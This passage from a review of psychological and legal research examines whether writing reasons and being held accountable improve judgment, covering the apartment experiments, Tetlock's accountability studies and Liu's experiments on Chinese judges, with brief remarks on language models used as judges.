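A is therefore the better choice, with a probability of about 58%. A person could state and check every part of this argument, because the experts' records are on the screen.

The participants did not write down reasons, and Forst and Glöckner found no sign that those who took their time switched to explicit step-by-step rules. Under both instructions, the model that best described most participants was one in which people weigh all the evidence at once, partly automatically. Careful thought seems to have improved the result without changing the method, perhaps because people caught misreadings and slips. That would be a smaller benefit than reasoning to a new conclusion.

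### The apartment experiment and its critics

In 2004 Ap Dijksterhuis published experiments that seemed to be evidence against deliberating at all about complex choices. In the design described in *Does unconscious thought outperform conscious thought on complex decisions?* (Thorsteinson and Withrow, 2009), participants read 48 pieces of information about several apartments, one with mostly good features and another with mostly bad ones. They rated the apartments immediately, after three minutes of thinking about them, or after three minutes on a distracting task. The distracted people's ratings separated the best apartment from the worst more clearly than the other groups' ratings did. Researchers have since given a version of this task to language models.

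Dijksterhuis and Nordgren explained the apartment result by proposing that conscious thought can hold only a few items at a time and gives too much weight to features that are plausible and easy to notice. They argued that unconscious thought has more capacity and weights the features better. Their claim about plausible features is close to Wilson and Schooler's explanation of the jam result, so if the apartment result held up, it would extend the jam finding from giving reasons to thinking hard in general.

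Payne and colleagues suspected that the fixed period was the problem. Three or four minutes may be longer than people want to spend on a simple comparison, and the extra time may lead them to dwell on minor points. In their experiments on gambles, one group could think for as long as they liked. This group did as well as the distracted group on one set of gambles and better on another, in which the bet most likely to win was not the most valuable one. On both sets, the self-paced group did better than people who had to think for a fixed time.

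Newell and colleagues questioned how Dijksterhuis had defined the best apartment. He had counted good features, which requires no weighting, so his results could not show that distracted people weight features better. Newell and colleagues built a set in which the apartment with the most good features was not the best one once features were weighted by importance. Distracted people and deliberators did about equally well. In a second experiment, 83% of deliberators who relied on memory chose the best apartment, compared with 78% of deliberators who could see all the information and 65% of distracted people, but the differences were not significant. Rey and colleagues found the opposite order, with 50% of deliberators choosing the best option, 63% of distracted people and 80% of those who chose at once. Those differences were not significant either.

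In 2008 Acker combined the existing experiments in a meta-analysis and found that distraction had an average advantage of 0.25 standard deviations, with large variation between studies. Most of the published experiments favoured distraction, and the unpublished ones favoured it less, so an average drawn largely from published work is probably too high.

Thorsteinson and Withrow ran a version with 153 students and added a group that spent four minutes listing reasons for and against each apartment. This group's ratings did not differ noticeably from those of people who thought silently, were distracted or answered at once. On average over all groups, the best apartment received 7.0 out of 9 and the worst 4.5. With fewer than 40 people in each group, the experiment could have missed a small effect, but it does not support the idea that listing reasons does serious harm on this task.

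In Thorsteinson and Withrow's second experiment, which used Dijksterhuis's fictional cars, writing seemed to help. Of the 41 participants who could take notes while the information about the cars was on the screen, 29 chose the best car, compared with 18 of the 37 who thought without notes. The difference is only just significant and was one of several comparisons, so the experiment needs repeating. They suggest that notes make up for limited memory and let people leave out what does not matter to them.

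### Reasons that people can state and check

Sieck and colleagues offered a rule that covers many of these results. Writing a justification makes whatever a person writes more prominent in their mind, so it should help when the relevant features are easy to put into words and hurt when they are not, because people then write about less relevant ones. Isler and colleagues' results with puzzles suggest a second condition, that the person can check the reason. For example, anyone can check whether "I overtook the second runner, so I take second place" is valid.

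The results for faces, plots and jams fit the rule well, but those for apartments fit only partly. Thorsteinson and Withrow point out that their participants read descriptions and never visited an apartment, so they had no impression that words could leave out. That explains why listing reasons did no harm, but under the rule it should also have helped, and it didn't.

Thinking about reasons can hurt judgment even when the reasons are easy to state and check. According to Thorsteinson and Withrow, Halberstadt and Levine had people predict the winners of college basketball games in a 1999 study, and those who thought about their reasons did worse than those who went by their gut feeling. The reasons for such a prediction might be that a team has won its last five games or that its best player is injured.

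One way to save the rule is to separate the features from their weights. A fan can say that a player is injured but probably not how many points the team will lose as a result. In the shares experiment, the screen showed the weights as the experts' past records, and careful thought helped. In the apartment experiment, counting good features was enough, so the weights did not matter. Wilson and Schooler's course experiment seems to follow the same pattern as basketball, since the students also judged from separate pieces of information. Thorsteinson and Withrow report that rating every piece of information did more harm than listing reasons. Each rating states a weight, but the person may have invented it on the spot.

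This revised rule is more plausible, but it was proposed after the results were known, and testing it would require an experiment that presents the same task with and without the weights. Insight problems, puzzles whose solution tends to come suddenly when a person sees the problem in a new way, are also difficult for the rule to explain. Sieck and colleagues cite experiments in which talking while working on such problems made people less likely to solve them. The solution, once found, is usually easy to state and check, but people cannot put the search for it into words. So explaining too early can do harm even on a task whose answer is easy to explain.

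The rule also leaves out how good the person's judgment was to begin with. Hogarth describes the choice between intuition and analysis as a trade-off between the bias in a person's first impression and the errors they are likely to make when working out the answer. Suppose working it out takes five steps and a person gets each step right 90% of the time. They get all five right in 0.9⁵, or 59%, of cases. Reasoning then makes them worse if their first impression is right 70% of the time, but nearly doubles their score if it is right 30% of the time, as it might be with a trick question. With only three steps, the reasoned answer is right 73% of the time, which is better than even the 70% impression.

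On this view, basketball predictions are poorly suited to giving reasons because people's impressions are already fairly good. Hogarth argues that people acquire accurate intuitions where they receive prompt and truthful feedback, and someone who follows a sport learns the result of every game within hours. The results for the engineers and their roads, the students and their stories, and the puzzles with a built-in trap also fit this view. But someone can explain almost any result by guessing afterwards how good the impressions were. A better test is to look at how well the control group in each experiment performs without giving reasons, and to predict the effect of reasons from that before looking at the other group.

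Whether writing a justification helps also depends on what the person knows. Lawson and colleagues illustrate this with a well-known problem about Linda, a former philosophy student who cared deeply about social justice. Most people rank "Linda is a bank teller and is active in the feminist movement" as more probable than "Linda is a bank teller". The first statement cannot be more probable, since every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. Stopping to think may remind people of this rule if they know it, but those who don't may just describe more carefully how much Linda sounds like a feminist.

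Even a person who knows the relevant rule has to notice that it applies, and experiments on framing show why this is difficult. In the best-known framing problem, people choose between two health programmes, and their choice tends to depend on whether the text describes the results as lives saved or lives lost. Isler and colleagues cite several studies in which asking for a justification reduced this effect, and others that cast doubt on the benefit. Simple arithmetic converts one description into the other, but people who see only one have no particular reason to do it, and can write a sensible justification for their choice without thinking of the other description.

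## Having to justify a judgment to someone else

In most of the experiments described so far, nobody was going to question the participants about their reasons. In the poster experiment, the women watched their written reasons go into a waste bin. Outside the laboratory, people who give reasons usually have to justify themselves to someone, as a teacher does to a student who disputes a grade, a manager to a board, or a court to the parties in a case. Accountability, the expectation of having to justify oneself, can change a judgment before the person gives any explanation.

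Much of the research goes back to the psychologist Philip Tetlock, who argued that the effect of having to justify a judgment depends on what people know about their audience and on whether they have already taken a position. He assumed that people avoid mental effort where they can. Someone who knows the audience's opinion can adopt it. Someone who doesn't know it has to think of objections that different critics might raise, which Tetlock called preemptive self-criticism. Someone who has already taken a position puts most of the effort into defending it.

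### Tetlock's three responses

In *Social and Cognitive Strategies for Coping With Accountability* (1989), Tetlock, Skitka and Boettger tested all three predictions in one experiment. They asked 325 people about four disputed policies: quotas for minority groups in university admissions and hiring, charging tuition at the University of California, a freeze on nuclear weapons, and the death penalty. The participants spent five minutes writing down their thoughts on each policy and rated it on three seven-point scales, such as unfair to fair. Half of them gave their ratings first.

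The researchers told some participants that their answers were anonymous and that people at another institution would analyse them. They told the others that they would have to explain and justify their opinions to another participant in a recorded conversation. In this second group, some heard nothing about their partner's views, some heard that the partner was consistently liberal, and some heard that the partner was consistently conservative.

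Two scorers then rated how complex the written thoughts were, from 1 to 7. A text that saw only one side of the death penalty, such as the immorality of killing, scored 1. A text that acknowledged both the horror of some crimes and the risk of executing an innocent person scored 3. To score 5, a writer had to connect such considerations, for example by supporting the penalty only for especially vicious crimes where guilt was certain. These are the average complexity scores and the average ratings of the policies, on which a higher number means a more liberal opinion:

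| Expected to answer to | Complexity, wrote first | Complexity, rated first | Opinion, wrote first | Opinion, rated first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 1.56 | 1.64 | 4.80 | 4.64 |
| Someone with unknown views | 2.05 | 1.39 | 4.68 | 4.50 |
| A liberal | 1.66 | 1.32 | 5.49 | 4.71 |
| A conservative | 1.76 | 1.47 | 4.37 | 4.67 |

People who wrote down their thoughts first shifted their ratings towards their partner's views when they knew those views. Those expecting to talk with a liberal gave ratings 0.69 points more liberal than people who expected no conversation, and those expecting a conservative gave ratings 0.43 points more conservative. The shift towards the conservative may have been smaller because the participants leaned liberal, as they wrote down 2.7 times as many liberal thoughts as conservative ones.

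People who rated the policies before writing down their thoughts shifted toward the partner's view so little that the change could be chance. If adopting the audience's view were close to a reflex, as Tetlock had supposed, they should have shifted as far as the people who wrote first. Participants apparently came to adopt the partner's view by thinking about it while they wrote. When the researchers corrected for the written thoughts, the shift became smaller but did not disappear, so it was probably partly a change in what people thought and partly a change in what they were willing to say.

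People who adopt their audience's views can move further from those who answer to a different audience. Tetlock and colleagues cite research on negotiators, who find it harder to compromise when they expect to justify the result to the group they represent, because the group favours a tough stance. Brown's *Do the Right Thing* (1999) makes a similar point about advertising agencies. Account managers answer to people who like figures and analysis, while creative staff answer to people who trust empathy and personal judgment. If both expect to justify themselves to their superiors, each side holds more firmly to its own way of deciding.

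Participants who wrote first and knew nothing of their partner's views had the most complex thoughts, scoring 2.05 on complexity compared with 1.56 for people who expected no conversation. They could have avoided an argument more easily by moving to the middle of the opinion scale (4), but their average opinion moved only from 4.80 to 4.68. The difference in complexity was statistically significant on three of the four policies but modest, since a score of 2.05 is about halfway between seeing one side of a question and acknowledging two.

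The order of writing and rating made a large difference. Among people who rated the policies before writing down their thoughts, those who expected questions wrote simpler and more one-sided thoughts than those who did not, with complexity scores of 1.32 to 1.47 against 1.64. People who expected no conversation wrote thoughts of about the same complexity whether they rated first or last, so people became defensive only when they had both taken a position and expected to answer for it.

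Fox and Staw found a more damaging form of this defensiveness in a 1979 experiment that Tetlock and colleagues also cite. Decision-makers put the most additional resources into a failing policy when their jobs were insecure and they had to answer to a sceptical board. Psych Safety's *Accountability*, a summary of Tetlock's 1985 statement of his theory, reports his view that there is reason to expect many biases to get worse when people must account for decisions they have already made.

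More complex thinking doesn't necessarily produce more accurate judgments, and the death penalty question has no correct answer to check them against. Conservative thoughts also often served to qualify otherwise liberal arguments, so a mostly liberal participant who mentioned the other side's best point automatically got a higher complexity score. To test whether accountability improves judgment, researchers need tasks on which people make recognisable errors.

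### When accountability reduces bias

Tetlock had already run several experiments in which some participants expected to justify their judgments. In one, people formed an impression of somebody from evidence presented piece by piece. Those who expected to justify their impression paid more attention to all the evidence and were more willing to revise a first impression that later evidence contradicted. In another, people read an essay and judged what its writer believed. Readers tend to assume that a writer means what the essay says, even if the writer was pressured to take that side, but those who expected to justify their judgment made this mistake less. In a third, by Tetlock and Kim, people predicted how others had answered a personality test. Those who expected to justify their predictions were less overconfident and more accurate.

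*Accounting for the effects of accountability* (Lerner and Tetlock, 1999) reviews research on when accountability weakens biases, strengthens them or makes no difference. The results do not support a general call for more accountability. Tetlock told *Government Executive* (2017) that most forms of accountability do not improve judgment, and that only carefully designed ones make people more self-critical. Accountability has to meet several conditions at once to have this effect.

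People must learn before they form an opinion that they will have to justify it. If they learn afterwards, they use the time to defend the opinion, as the participants who rated first did.

Having to justify a judgment improves it only if people don't know what their audience thinks. If they know, they can adopt the audience's view without working the question out. Otherwise, the safest preparation is to find the weak points in their own view, since the audience might raise any of them.

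Tetlock says that people also need to respect their audience, and it helps if the audience knows the subject and wants an accurate answer. People can get by with a plausible story if they expect the questioner to be ignorant or indifferent, and they may not prepare at all if they think the questioner has no right to ask.

What the audience will ask about also matters. People have more reason to examine their method when they expect questions about how they reached a judgment than when they expect to hear only whether it turned out well, because a good method can still produce a bad result.

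The last condition is that the mistake must come from carelessness, such as clinging to a first impression. Accountability can correct such mistakes because it makes people pay more attention to the information in front of them, but it doesn't teach them a rule they never learned. For example, someone who doesn't know that a person can't be more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller gains little from having to justify the answer.

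### When accountability makes judgment worse

Extra attention harms judgment when some of the information is irrelevant. In a 1989 experiment, Tetlock and Boettger found that accountability made people more easily distracted by information of little predictive value. Psychologists call this the dilution effect, in which irrelevant information weakens the influence of relevant information. *Structuring Accountability Systems in Organizations*, by Tetlock and Mellers, cites the experiment among the cases where accountability does harm.

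An invented example shows how it works. Suppose that the average grade at a university is 3.0 out of 4, that students who study as many hours as Anna average 3.6, and that students who study as few hours as Ben average 2.2. Someone who knows only the hours predicts 3.6 for Anna and 2.2 for Ben. The person then also learns that both of them play tennis once a week, which has no bearing on grades. The right predictions are still 3.6 and 2.2. But a person who treats the tennis as another piece of evidence may reason that it suggests an average student, and mix that 3.0 into the prediction:

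- If the tennis gets a third of the weight, Anna's prediction is 2/3 × 3.6 + 1/3 × 3.0 = 3.4, and Ben's is 2/3 × 2.2 + 1/3 × 3.0 = 2.47.
- If the tennis gets half of the weight, Anna's prediction is 3.3 and Ben's is 2.6.

The predicted gap between the two students shrinks from 1.4 points to 0.93 and then to 0.7, although no one has learned anything to suggest that the students are more alike. People who expect to justify a prediction may give the tennis more weight because they want to show that they overlooked nothing.

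This may not all be a mistake. In ordinary conversation people mention things because they matter, so a participant may reasonably assume that the researcher mentioned the tennis for a reason. Tetlock, Lerner and Boettger (1996) considered whether the dilution effect is a judgmental bias, a conversational convention "or a bit of both". If convention explains the effect, it should be weaker when people know that much of the information they are given is irrelevant.

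Itamar Simonson described a different kind of harm in *Choice Based on Reasons* (1989). He proposed that people who are unsure what they prefer choose the option with the best reasons behind it, and that this lets irrelevant options affect the choice. Suppose one camera scores 80 for picture quality and costs $400, and another scores 60 and costs $250. Choosing between them is hard because one is better and the other is cheaper. Now a shop adds a third camera that scores 75 and costs $450. Nobody should buy it, but it gives people a ready argument for the first camera, which beats it on both quality and price, while the $250 camera beats it only on price. Researchers call the resulting shift towards the first camera the attraction effect.

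Simonson found that the attraction effect tended to be stronger among people who expected to justify their choice to others. Such people favour options that are easy to defend, and it is easy to defend an option that is better than another on both counts. Their choices can be judged for consistency but not for accuracy, because there is no correct camera. A person who prefers the $250 camera when two are on the shelf but the $400 camera when there are three is inconsistent, because the third camera should not have affected the choice between the other two.

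Simonson also predicted that options would gain buyers by being in the middle of a range, since a compromise is easy to defend too, and his results agreed. Other findings fit the idea that people who have to answer for a choice prefer one that nobody will blame them for. Tetlock and Mellers cite experiments in which accountable people became more averse to risk and to options whose odds they did not know. In another experiment, from 1994, Tetlock and Boettger found that accountability strengthened the preference for leaving things as they are when a change would create victims. The result closest to Simonson's comes from a 2003 study by Barber and colleagues, in which accountability made people more susceptible to reasoning that seemed plausible but was wrong.

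Accountability can also change which mistakes people make without making them better at the task. Tetlock and Mellers illustrate this with analysts who must say which countries are secretly developing nuclear weapons. The evidence for some countries is ambiguous, so any analyst will make errors and can only choose how much evidence is enough for a warning. Given 100 countries that are developing weapons and 100 that are not, an analyst might correctly warn about 70 of the first group and wrongly warn about 10 of the second, making 40 errors. After a public outcry over a missed case, the same analyst might warn on weaker evidence, catching 95 but raising 44 false alarms, for a total of 49 errors. An inspector who counted only missed cases would conclude that accountability had worked.

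### Answering for the process or for the outcome

Process accountability means having to justify how one reached a judgment, while outcome accountability means answering only for how it turned out. Tetlock and Mellers set out the case for each in a chapter written for American intelligence agencies, which have to decide how to assess their analysts.

The main argument against outcome accountability is that results depend partly on luck. If one analyst is right 70% of the time and another 60%, and each makes ten predictions, the weaker analyst will do at least as well about 40% of the time. People who fear blame for bad luck may stay close to the consensus or keep insisting that an early forecast was right but premature. They may also manipulate the score. Managers at the food company H. J. Heinz, who received bonuses only if earnings rose from the year before, shifted the timing of shipments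 and paid in advance for services to show steady growth, at a cost to the company.

Process accountability also has weaknesses. Analysts can follow every rule on paper while approving each other's work without checking it, and they may spend time showing their superiors how rigorous they are instead of working on the problem. Dissenters who depart from the approved method get no credit when they turn out to be right. Many organisations therefore combine process and outcome accountability. Some banks, for example, reward traders only for profits made within set risk limits.

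Experiments comparing process accountability with outcome accountability give mixed results. *The effects of process and outcome accountability on judgment process and performance* (De Langhe, van Osselaer and Wierenga, 2011) reports three studies in which people judged things from several pieces of information. Process accountability led to better judgments than outcome accountability on fairly simple tasks, where each piece of information adds its own share to the answer, but not on complex tasks, where the pieces interact. The researchers attribute this to process accountability improving step-by-step analysis, which suits only the simple tasks.

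*The Effect of Outcome vs. Process Accountability-Focus on Performance* (2022) pooled nine experiments by various teams and found no overall difference between outcome and process accountability. The average difference was 0.09 standard deviations, with a margin of error that included zero. But process accountability was better by 0.96 standard deviations on the three simple tasks, and outcome accountability was better by 0.48 on the six complex ones.

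The split by task complexity deserves little confidence. Results still varied widely within each group, and after the experiments were over, two reviewers decided which tasks counted as complex. They classed the task from the 2011 paper as complex, although that paper found an advantage for process accountability on only some versions of the task. The summary of the experiments also contains apparent errors. It lists the same group sizes, 207 and 215 people, for two unrelated studies, and its groups add up to 1,362 people, not the 1,080 that the article reports.

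A larger gap in this research is that comparing process with outcome accountability cannot show whether either is better than no accountability. Hoffmann, Gaissmaier and von Helversen (2017), in *Justifying the judgment process affects neither judgment accuracy, nor strategy use*, made the missing comparison. They showed people drawings of bugs and asked how poisonous each bug was, from 0 to 50. The bugs differed in the length of their legs, antennae and wings and in their number of spots, each scored from 0 to 5. Participants saw the right answer after each of 250 guesses, so they could learn as they went.

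In one experiment, with 110 people, a bug's toxicity was a weighted sum of its four features, 4a + 3b + 2c + d. People do well on this task if they work out roughly how much each feature matters. In another experiment, with 144 people, the formula also multiplied features together, and people did better if they remembered similar bugs. Hoffmann and colleagues expected that having to justify how they reached their judgments would push people towards working out rules, which should help in the first experiment and hurt in the second.

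After 20 of the 250 guesses, chosen at random, some participants had to explain their guess so that another person could make the same one. The closer the other person's guess was to theirs, the better their chance of winning a 50-euro voucher. In the experiment with multiplied features, some other participants instead stated how much each feature had contributed to their guess. Everyone then judged 15 new bugs without feedback or explanations.

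Having to justify their guesses did not change how well people judged the new bugs. When the features were multiplied, the typical error was 6.2 points for people who gave explanations, 5.7 for those who divided up their guesses and 5.5 for those who did neither. With the weighted sum, it was 6.2 with explanations and 5.8 without. The researchers calculated that the weighted-sum result was about 11 times as likely if explanations bring no improvement as if they do. People who gave explanations were also no more likely to rely on rules. With the weighted sum, a rule described the guesses of 43 of the 55 people who gave explanations and 48 of the 55 who did not.

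Explaining a guess changed only the participants' confidence. After each guess, they estimated how far off they were. When they had just explained a guess, they expected an error about a fifth to a quarter of a standard deviation larger than for the guesses immediately before and after it. The doubt was temporary and did not improve their next guesses. People who gave more informative explanations did not judge more accurately, and most explanations mentioned only superficial features.

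Hoffmann and colleagues suggest that process accountability may have looked good in earlier studies because outcome accountability made people's judgments worse. They point to a 1996 study by Siegel-Jacobs and Yates, who also found that process accountability did not improve accuracy. It did make people's confidence more realistic, but also led them to consider irrelevant information more often, much as in the dilution effect.

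But the bug experiments were not a strong test of accountability in Tetlock's sense. Participants explained themselves on fewer than one guess in ten, and they already earned money for every good guess, so they may have been trying as hard as they could. The reader of their explanations was going to copy their guesses, not criticise them. Hoffmann and colleagues acknowledge that expecting an interview might have put more pressure on people.

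### How well the findings have held up

The systematic review *Lessons from five decades of experimental and behavioral research on accountability* (Aleksovska et al., 2019) covers 266 experiments in 211 articles from 1970 to 2016. The reviewers started from 6,559 publications and read 594 in full. They report that accountability has many desirable effects on how individuals decide and behave, but also negative ones. Tetlock is an author of only 13 of the 211 articles, so the older findings do not rest on one laboratory.

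The reviewers' method of combining results limits what anyone can conclude from them. They gave each test of an effect +1 if it was positive, −1 if it was negative and 0 if there was no effect, and averaged these numbers. The average ignores sample size, so two positive experiments with 30 people each and a null result with 400 people would give 0.67, although most of the evidence would suggest no effect. It shows whether researchers usually found an effect in the expected direction, but not how large the effect was. Experiments that found an effect are also more likely to be published. Decision quality is the most relevant outcome for whether accountability improves judgment, but researchers had tested it only 26 times.

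Most of these experiments gave students artificial tasks in a laboratory. A later experiment, described by the research project Accountable Governance, adapted a classic study to a more realistic setting and gave professional regulators and students a case with conflicting and incomplete information. The regulators who expected to account for their judgment recalled the information more accurately and did not give too much weight to what they had read last. This supports the older claim that accountability makes people attend to all the evidence.

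There is less evidence about bias against groups of people. *Does accountability always work?* (Roddel, 2021) describes University of Notre Dame research which found that people who set aside a bias in one decision find it hard to do so again in the next. A single laboratory session would usually miss this. People often recommend accountability as a way to reduce discrimination, but what its researchers call the first field experiment to test this in a workplace appeared only in July 2026 (*A Field Experiment Testing Whether Accountability Reduces Racial Gaps in Performance Evaluations*).

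### What accountability needs in a person

Tetlock's account assumes that people care what the audience thinks of them, and his participants did seem to. On a seven-point scale, those who expected a conversation rated their nervousness at 4.30, compared with 3.11 for those who did not. They also felt more embarrassed, though they enjoyed the experiment more. If this concern drives the effects, they should be stronger in people who worry more about others' opinions, but the evidence for this is mixed. Socially anxious participants were more defensive when they had already rated the policies and expected to face a conservative. Tetlock and colleagues also describe them as more self-critical when they did not know the audience's views, but print that correlation with a minus sign, which would mean the opposite. When they knew their partner's views, socially anxious participants did not shift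 their positions towards them any more than others did.

The person also needs some idea of what the audience might think. Some participants had been told that their audience was liberal or conservative. The others had to imagine a stranger who might object to executing an innocent person or to sparing a murderer, and prepare for both objections. An idea of the audience's views is easier to imitate in a model judge, for instance by describing an audience in the prompt, than concern about what the audience thinks. Without that concern, even a person who knows exactly what the audience thinks has no motive to agree with it or to prepare for its objections. Hoffmann's participants had some reason to care about their reader, because a prize depended on it. But the reader had no opinion about the bugs that they could adopt or argue with, and having to explain themselves mainly made them doubt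 briefly whether they were right.

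## Court judges who write their reasons before deciding

Court judges are the people whose work most resembles that of a language model used as a judge. They apply standards that others set to cases that others bring, and many must explain their decisions in writing. Countries with codified law usually require written reasons, but in the United States only a small share of decisions come with a written opinion.

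American judges say that a decision sometimes "won't write", meaning that a judge tries to write out the reasons for it, finds that they do not hold up, and changes the decision. Richard Posner, a federal appeals judge, wrote that reasoning that seemed sound in the head "may seem half-baked when written down". These are judges' impressions of their own thinking, and Liu (2016), in *Formality, Procedure, and Judicial Behavior*, tested the idea in experiments on serving judges in Zhejiang, China. Liu (2018), in *Does Reason Writing Reduce Decision Bias?*, published the main results along with another experiment on judges who leave the writing to someone else.

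### A robbery victim with a bribe in her handbag

In September 2016, 145 judges on a training course in Hangzhou read a short criminal case. In it, three men smash the windows of Ms Long's car, take a handbag containing 80,360 yuan and flee on a motorcycle. She chases them in the car and knocks them down, and one of them dies. The judges had to decide whether she acted in legitimate self-defence and should be acquitted, or used excessive self-defence and should be convicted of manslaughter, and then set a prison sentence.

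About half of the judges also read that Ms Long was a government official, that the money was a bribe she had solicited that day, and that a separate trial would deal with the bribery. These facts have no bearing on whether she defended herself lawfully, but they make her easier to dislike.

Liu also divided the judges by how they reached their decision. One group went straight to the verdict. Another first wrote down the legal and factual reasons that could justify each of the two verdicts. A third had to wait a minute, which Liu told them to spend rereading the case and considering the proper decision.

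| | Decided directly | Wrote reasons first | Waited a minute first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average sentence, bribe mentioned | 2.04 years | 0.96 years | 0.98 years |
| Average sentence, no bribe | 0.74 years | 0.62 years | 0.65 years |
| Convicted, bribe mentioned | 71% | 57% | 62% |
| Convicted, no bribe | 56% | 60% | 48% |
| Average time before deciding | 206 seconds | 322 seconds | 284 seconds |
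| Confidence in the decision | 72% | 64% | 66% |

The bribe added 1.30 years to the average sentence when judges decided directly and 0.34 years when they wrote reasons first. Its effect fell from about 0.9 to about 0.3 standard deviations, calculated from Liu's standard errors. Writing reasons hardly changed the sentences of judges who had not read about the bribe, so the improvement came from judges who had.

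The evidence for this improvement is weaker than it looks from the averages. Each group had only 20 to 27 judges, and chance would produce a difference as large as that between 1.30 and 0.34 about 7 times in 100. The true reduction could be anywhere from roughly zero to two years. The bribe had no statistically reliable effect on the verdicts in any group, so the evidence comes only from the sentences the judges gave.

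Writing reasons might also have narrowed the gap by making judges respond less to everything, including facts that should matter. Wilson and Schooler suspected something similar of students who rated every attribute of every course. Liu tested for this in judges with a second case, in which a waiter whose employer owed him three months' pay steals 23,172 yuan. Some judges read that he had recently served a prison term for theft, which is a ground for a longer sentence under Chinese law. The earlier conviction added 1.05 years to the sentence when judges decided directly, 1.00 when they wrote reasons and 0.84 when they waited. Judges who wrote reasons evidently still gave full weight to a legally relevant fact.

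However, the writing task differed between the cases. For the theft, judges explained only why the sentence they were going to give was appropriate. This difference may also explain why their confidence fell after they wrote about Ms Long but rose slightly, from 70% to 76%, after they wrote about the waiter. Liu takes the fall as a sign that reasoning had conflicted with a first emotional reaction. A simpler explanation is that people feel less sure after writing down the best case for the verdict they are about to reject.

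### Why a pause may do as well

The one-minute wait reduced the effect of the bribe about as much as writing did, to 0.33 years. If waiting alone has this effect, writing reasons may add nothing beyond the extra time. Liu cautiously concludes that writing works by making judges deliberate.

With so few judges, though, the experiment cannot show that the two procedures are equally good. Given the standard errors, writing could be about a year better or a year worse than waiting. The bribe raised the conviction rate by 14 percentage points after a wait and did not raise it after writing, which may reflect a real difference between the procedures or chance.

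The judges who waited also had the case in front of them and were told to consider it, and many probably weighed arguments for both sides in their heads. Their results therefore show that judges may not need to write down their reasons, but they don't show whether judges need to reason about the case at all. A group that spent the minute on a crossword, as one of Sieck and colleagues' groups did, would have been a better test of the effect of time alone.

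In Isler and colleagues' experiment, telling people to think about a trick puzzle for at least 20 seconds did little good. The result for judges may differ because a judge's irritation with a corrupt official fades, while a tempting wrong answer still looks right a minute later. Judges who reread the case may also have had a second chance to notice that a separate trial would deal with the bribe.

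An earlier experiment in Liu's thesis also suggests that judges need not write about the case itself. Of 40 judges who first had to answer a difficult question about a legal definition irrelevant to the case, 27 chose the verdict that Liu regarded as less impulsive, compared with 17 of 37 judges who had not seen the question. The difference is borderline statistically significant. A reminder of legal ways of thinking may have been enough to produce it.

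Worry about readers is a less likely explanation. In another experiment, with about 50 judges, Liu told some of them that law students at Peking University would discuss their decisions and reasons without learning who had written them. These judges' decisions did not differ noticeably from the others'. This fits Tetlock's account of accountability, because the judges were anonymous and would not have to face their critics.

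### Leaving the writing to someone else

In a further experiment, published in 2018, Liu studied judges who delegate the writing of their reasons, as many do to law clerks, and found that delegation reinforced their biases. Losing the time spent writing does not easily explain this, since it should leave a judge about as biased as one who decides directly, not more biased. A more likely explanation is that judges who delegate never discover when a decision cannot be justified in writing, and then receive a competent text that makes it look well founded.

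Language models have made it more common for judges to decide before the reasons are written. Liu and Li (2024) describe how judges in Shenzhen decide a case, have a model generate reasoning to support the decision, and then revise the text into the final judgment. They expect this to amplify errors by strengthening the judge's existing beliefs, but their experiment with real judges gave mixed evidence. According to Zheng (2026), Shenzhen's judges each handled an average of 744 cases in 2025, 249 more than the year before, and the city's court said that dozens more Chinese cities would adopt the system.

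### Legal reasons for a biased result

Judges can also use their written reasons to defend a bias. In *Legal Techniques for Rationalizing Biased Judicial Decisions*, Liu and Li (2019) ran experiments in which irrelevant facts influenced Chinese judges, and then studied how the judges justified the results. Katz, in *Reducing Sympathy Bias*, describes one of the cases, in which a landlord delayed a tenant's move-in date. Judges awarded the tenant more compensation when the description of the landlord showed poor moral character.

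Liu and Li found that judges interpreted vague standards and legal concepts to suit the result. They also manipulated whether a rule applied, asserted or denied that one event caused another or that somebody could have foreseen it, and drew different conclusions from the same facts. These are ordinary steps in legal argument, which makes the bias hard to spot. For example, if the tenant claims two weeks of hotel bills, a judge who dislikes the landlord can write that the landlord should have foreseen them, and a judge who likes the landlord can write that the tenant should have stayed with friends. Neither opinion would look odd by itself, so the pattern is visible only in a comparison of many judges who read different versions of the case.

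Spamann and Klöhn obtained a similar result in 2016 with materials from a real appeal at an international tribunal. They varied the defendant's personal characteristics, which were legally irrelevant, and whether an earlier decision favoured the defendant. According to Katz, the characteristics changed the rate at which judges upheld the conviction by up to 45%, while the earlier decision had no such effect. Yet the judges' written reasons discussed only law and policy.

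Katz takes this silence as a sign that the judges did not know what had influenced them. The silence does not prove that, because judges who knew would have good reason not to mention the influence. Liu and Li write of judges influenced by factors that "they know they should not consider", which sounds more deliberate.

In *Judicial Decision-Making*, a survey of experiments on judges, Engel (2022) explains how people can rationalise without being dishonest. When evidence is ambiguous, people look for a story that makes sense of all of it. They reason from the evidence to a provisional conclusion, and also from that conclusion back to a new reading of the evidence, until the two fit. By the end, they sincerely believe that the evidence supports the verdict. In experiments, people randomly assigned to represent one side of a dispute became partisan while believing that they were impartial.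 This may help explain why only one of the 128 judges who answered Liu's question about emotions said that emotions often influenced their decisions.

### How reasons can both reduce bias and hide it

The two sets of findings are compatible partly because writing reasons reduced the effect of the bribe without removing it. A gap of 0.34 years remained, though it could be due to chance. Any judge who still punished Ms Long for the bribe would need lawful-sounding grounds for the longer sentence, the kind of grounds Liu and Li studied. Judgments could therefore be less biased overall while the biased ones that remain appear legally justified.

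The order of writing and deciding also matters. Liu points out that Spamann and Klöhn's judges wrote their reasons after reaching a verdict they could not revise, so writing them could not correct it. An earlier experiment by Liu, with 81 judges, varied only whether they wrote their reasons before or after deciding. In the case, a poor man rushing his wife to hospital to give birth hit another man with his motorcycle, and the victim spent 56 days in hospital. Chinese law required full compensation, but the driver's circumstances invited sympathy. Of the judges who wrote their reasons first, 24 of 37 (65%) ordered full compensation, compared with 14 of 44 (32%) of those who decided first. Those who decided first were also more confident (69% against 56%). This resembles Tetlock's finding that people who have already taken a position defend it.

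What the judges had to write about may matter as much as when they wrote. In the robbery case, they had to write about both verdicts, much like the Swedish judges in another experiment who were asked for reasons for and against. A court opinion normally argues for one side, and judges who write only that side may find no reason to question their first reaction. Liu's experiment on order suggests that the two-sided instruction isn't essential, but it doesn't show how much the instruction added.

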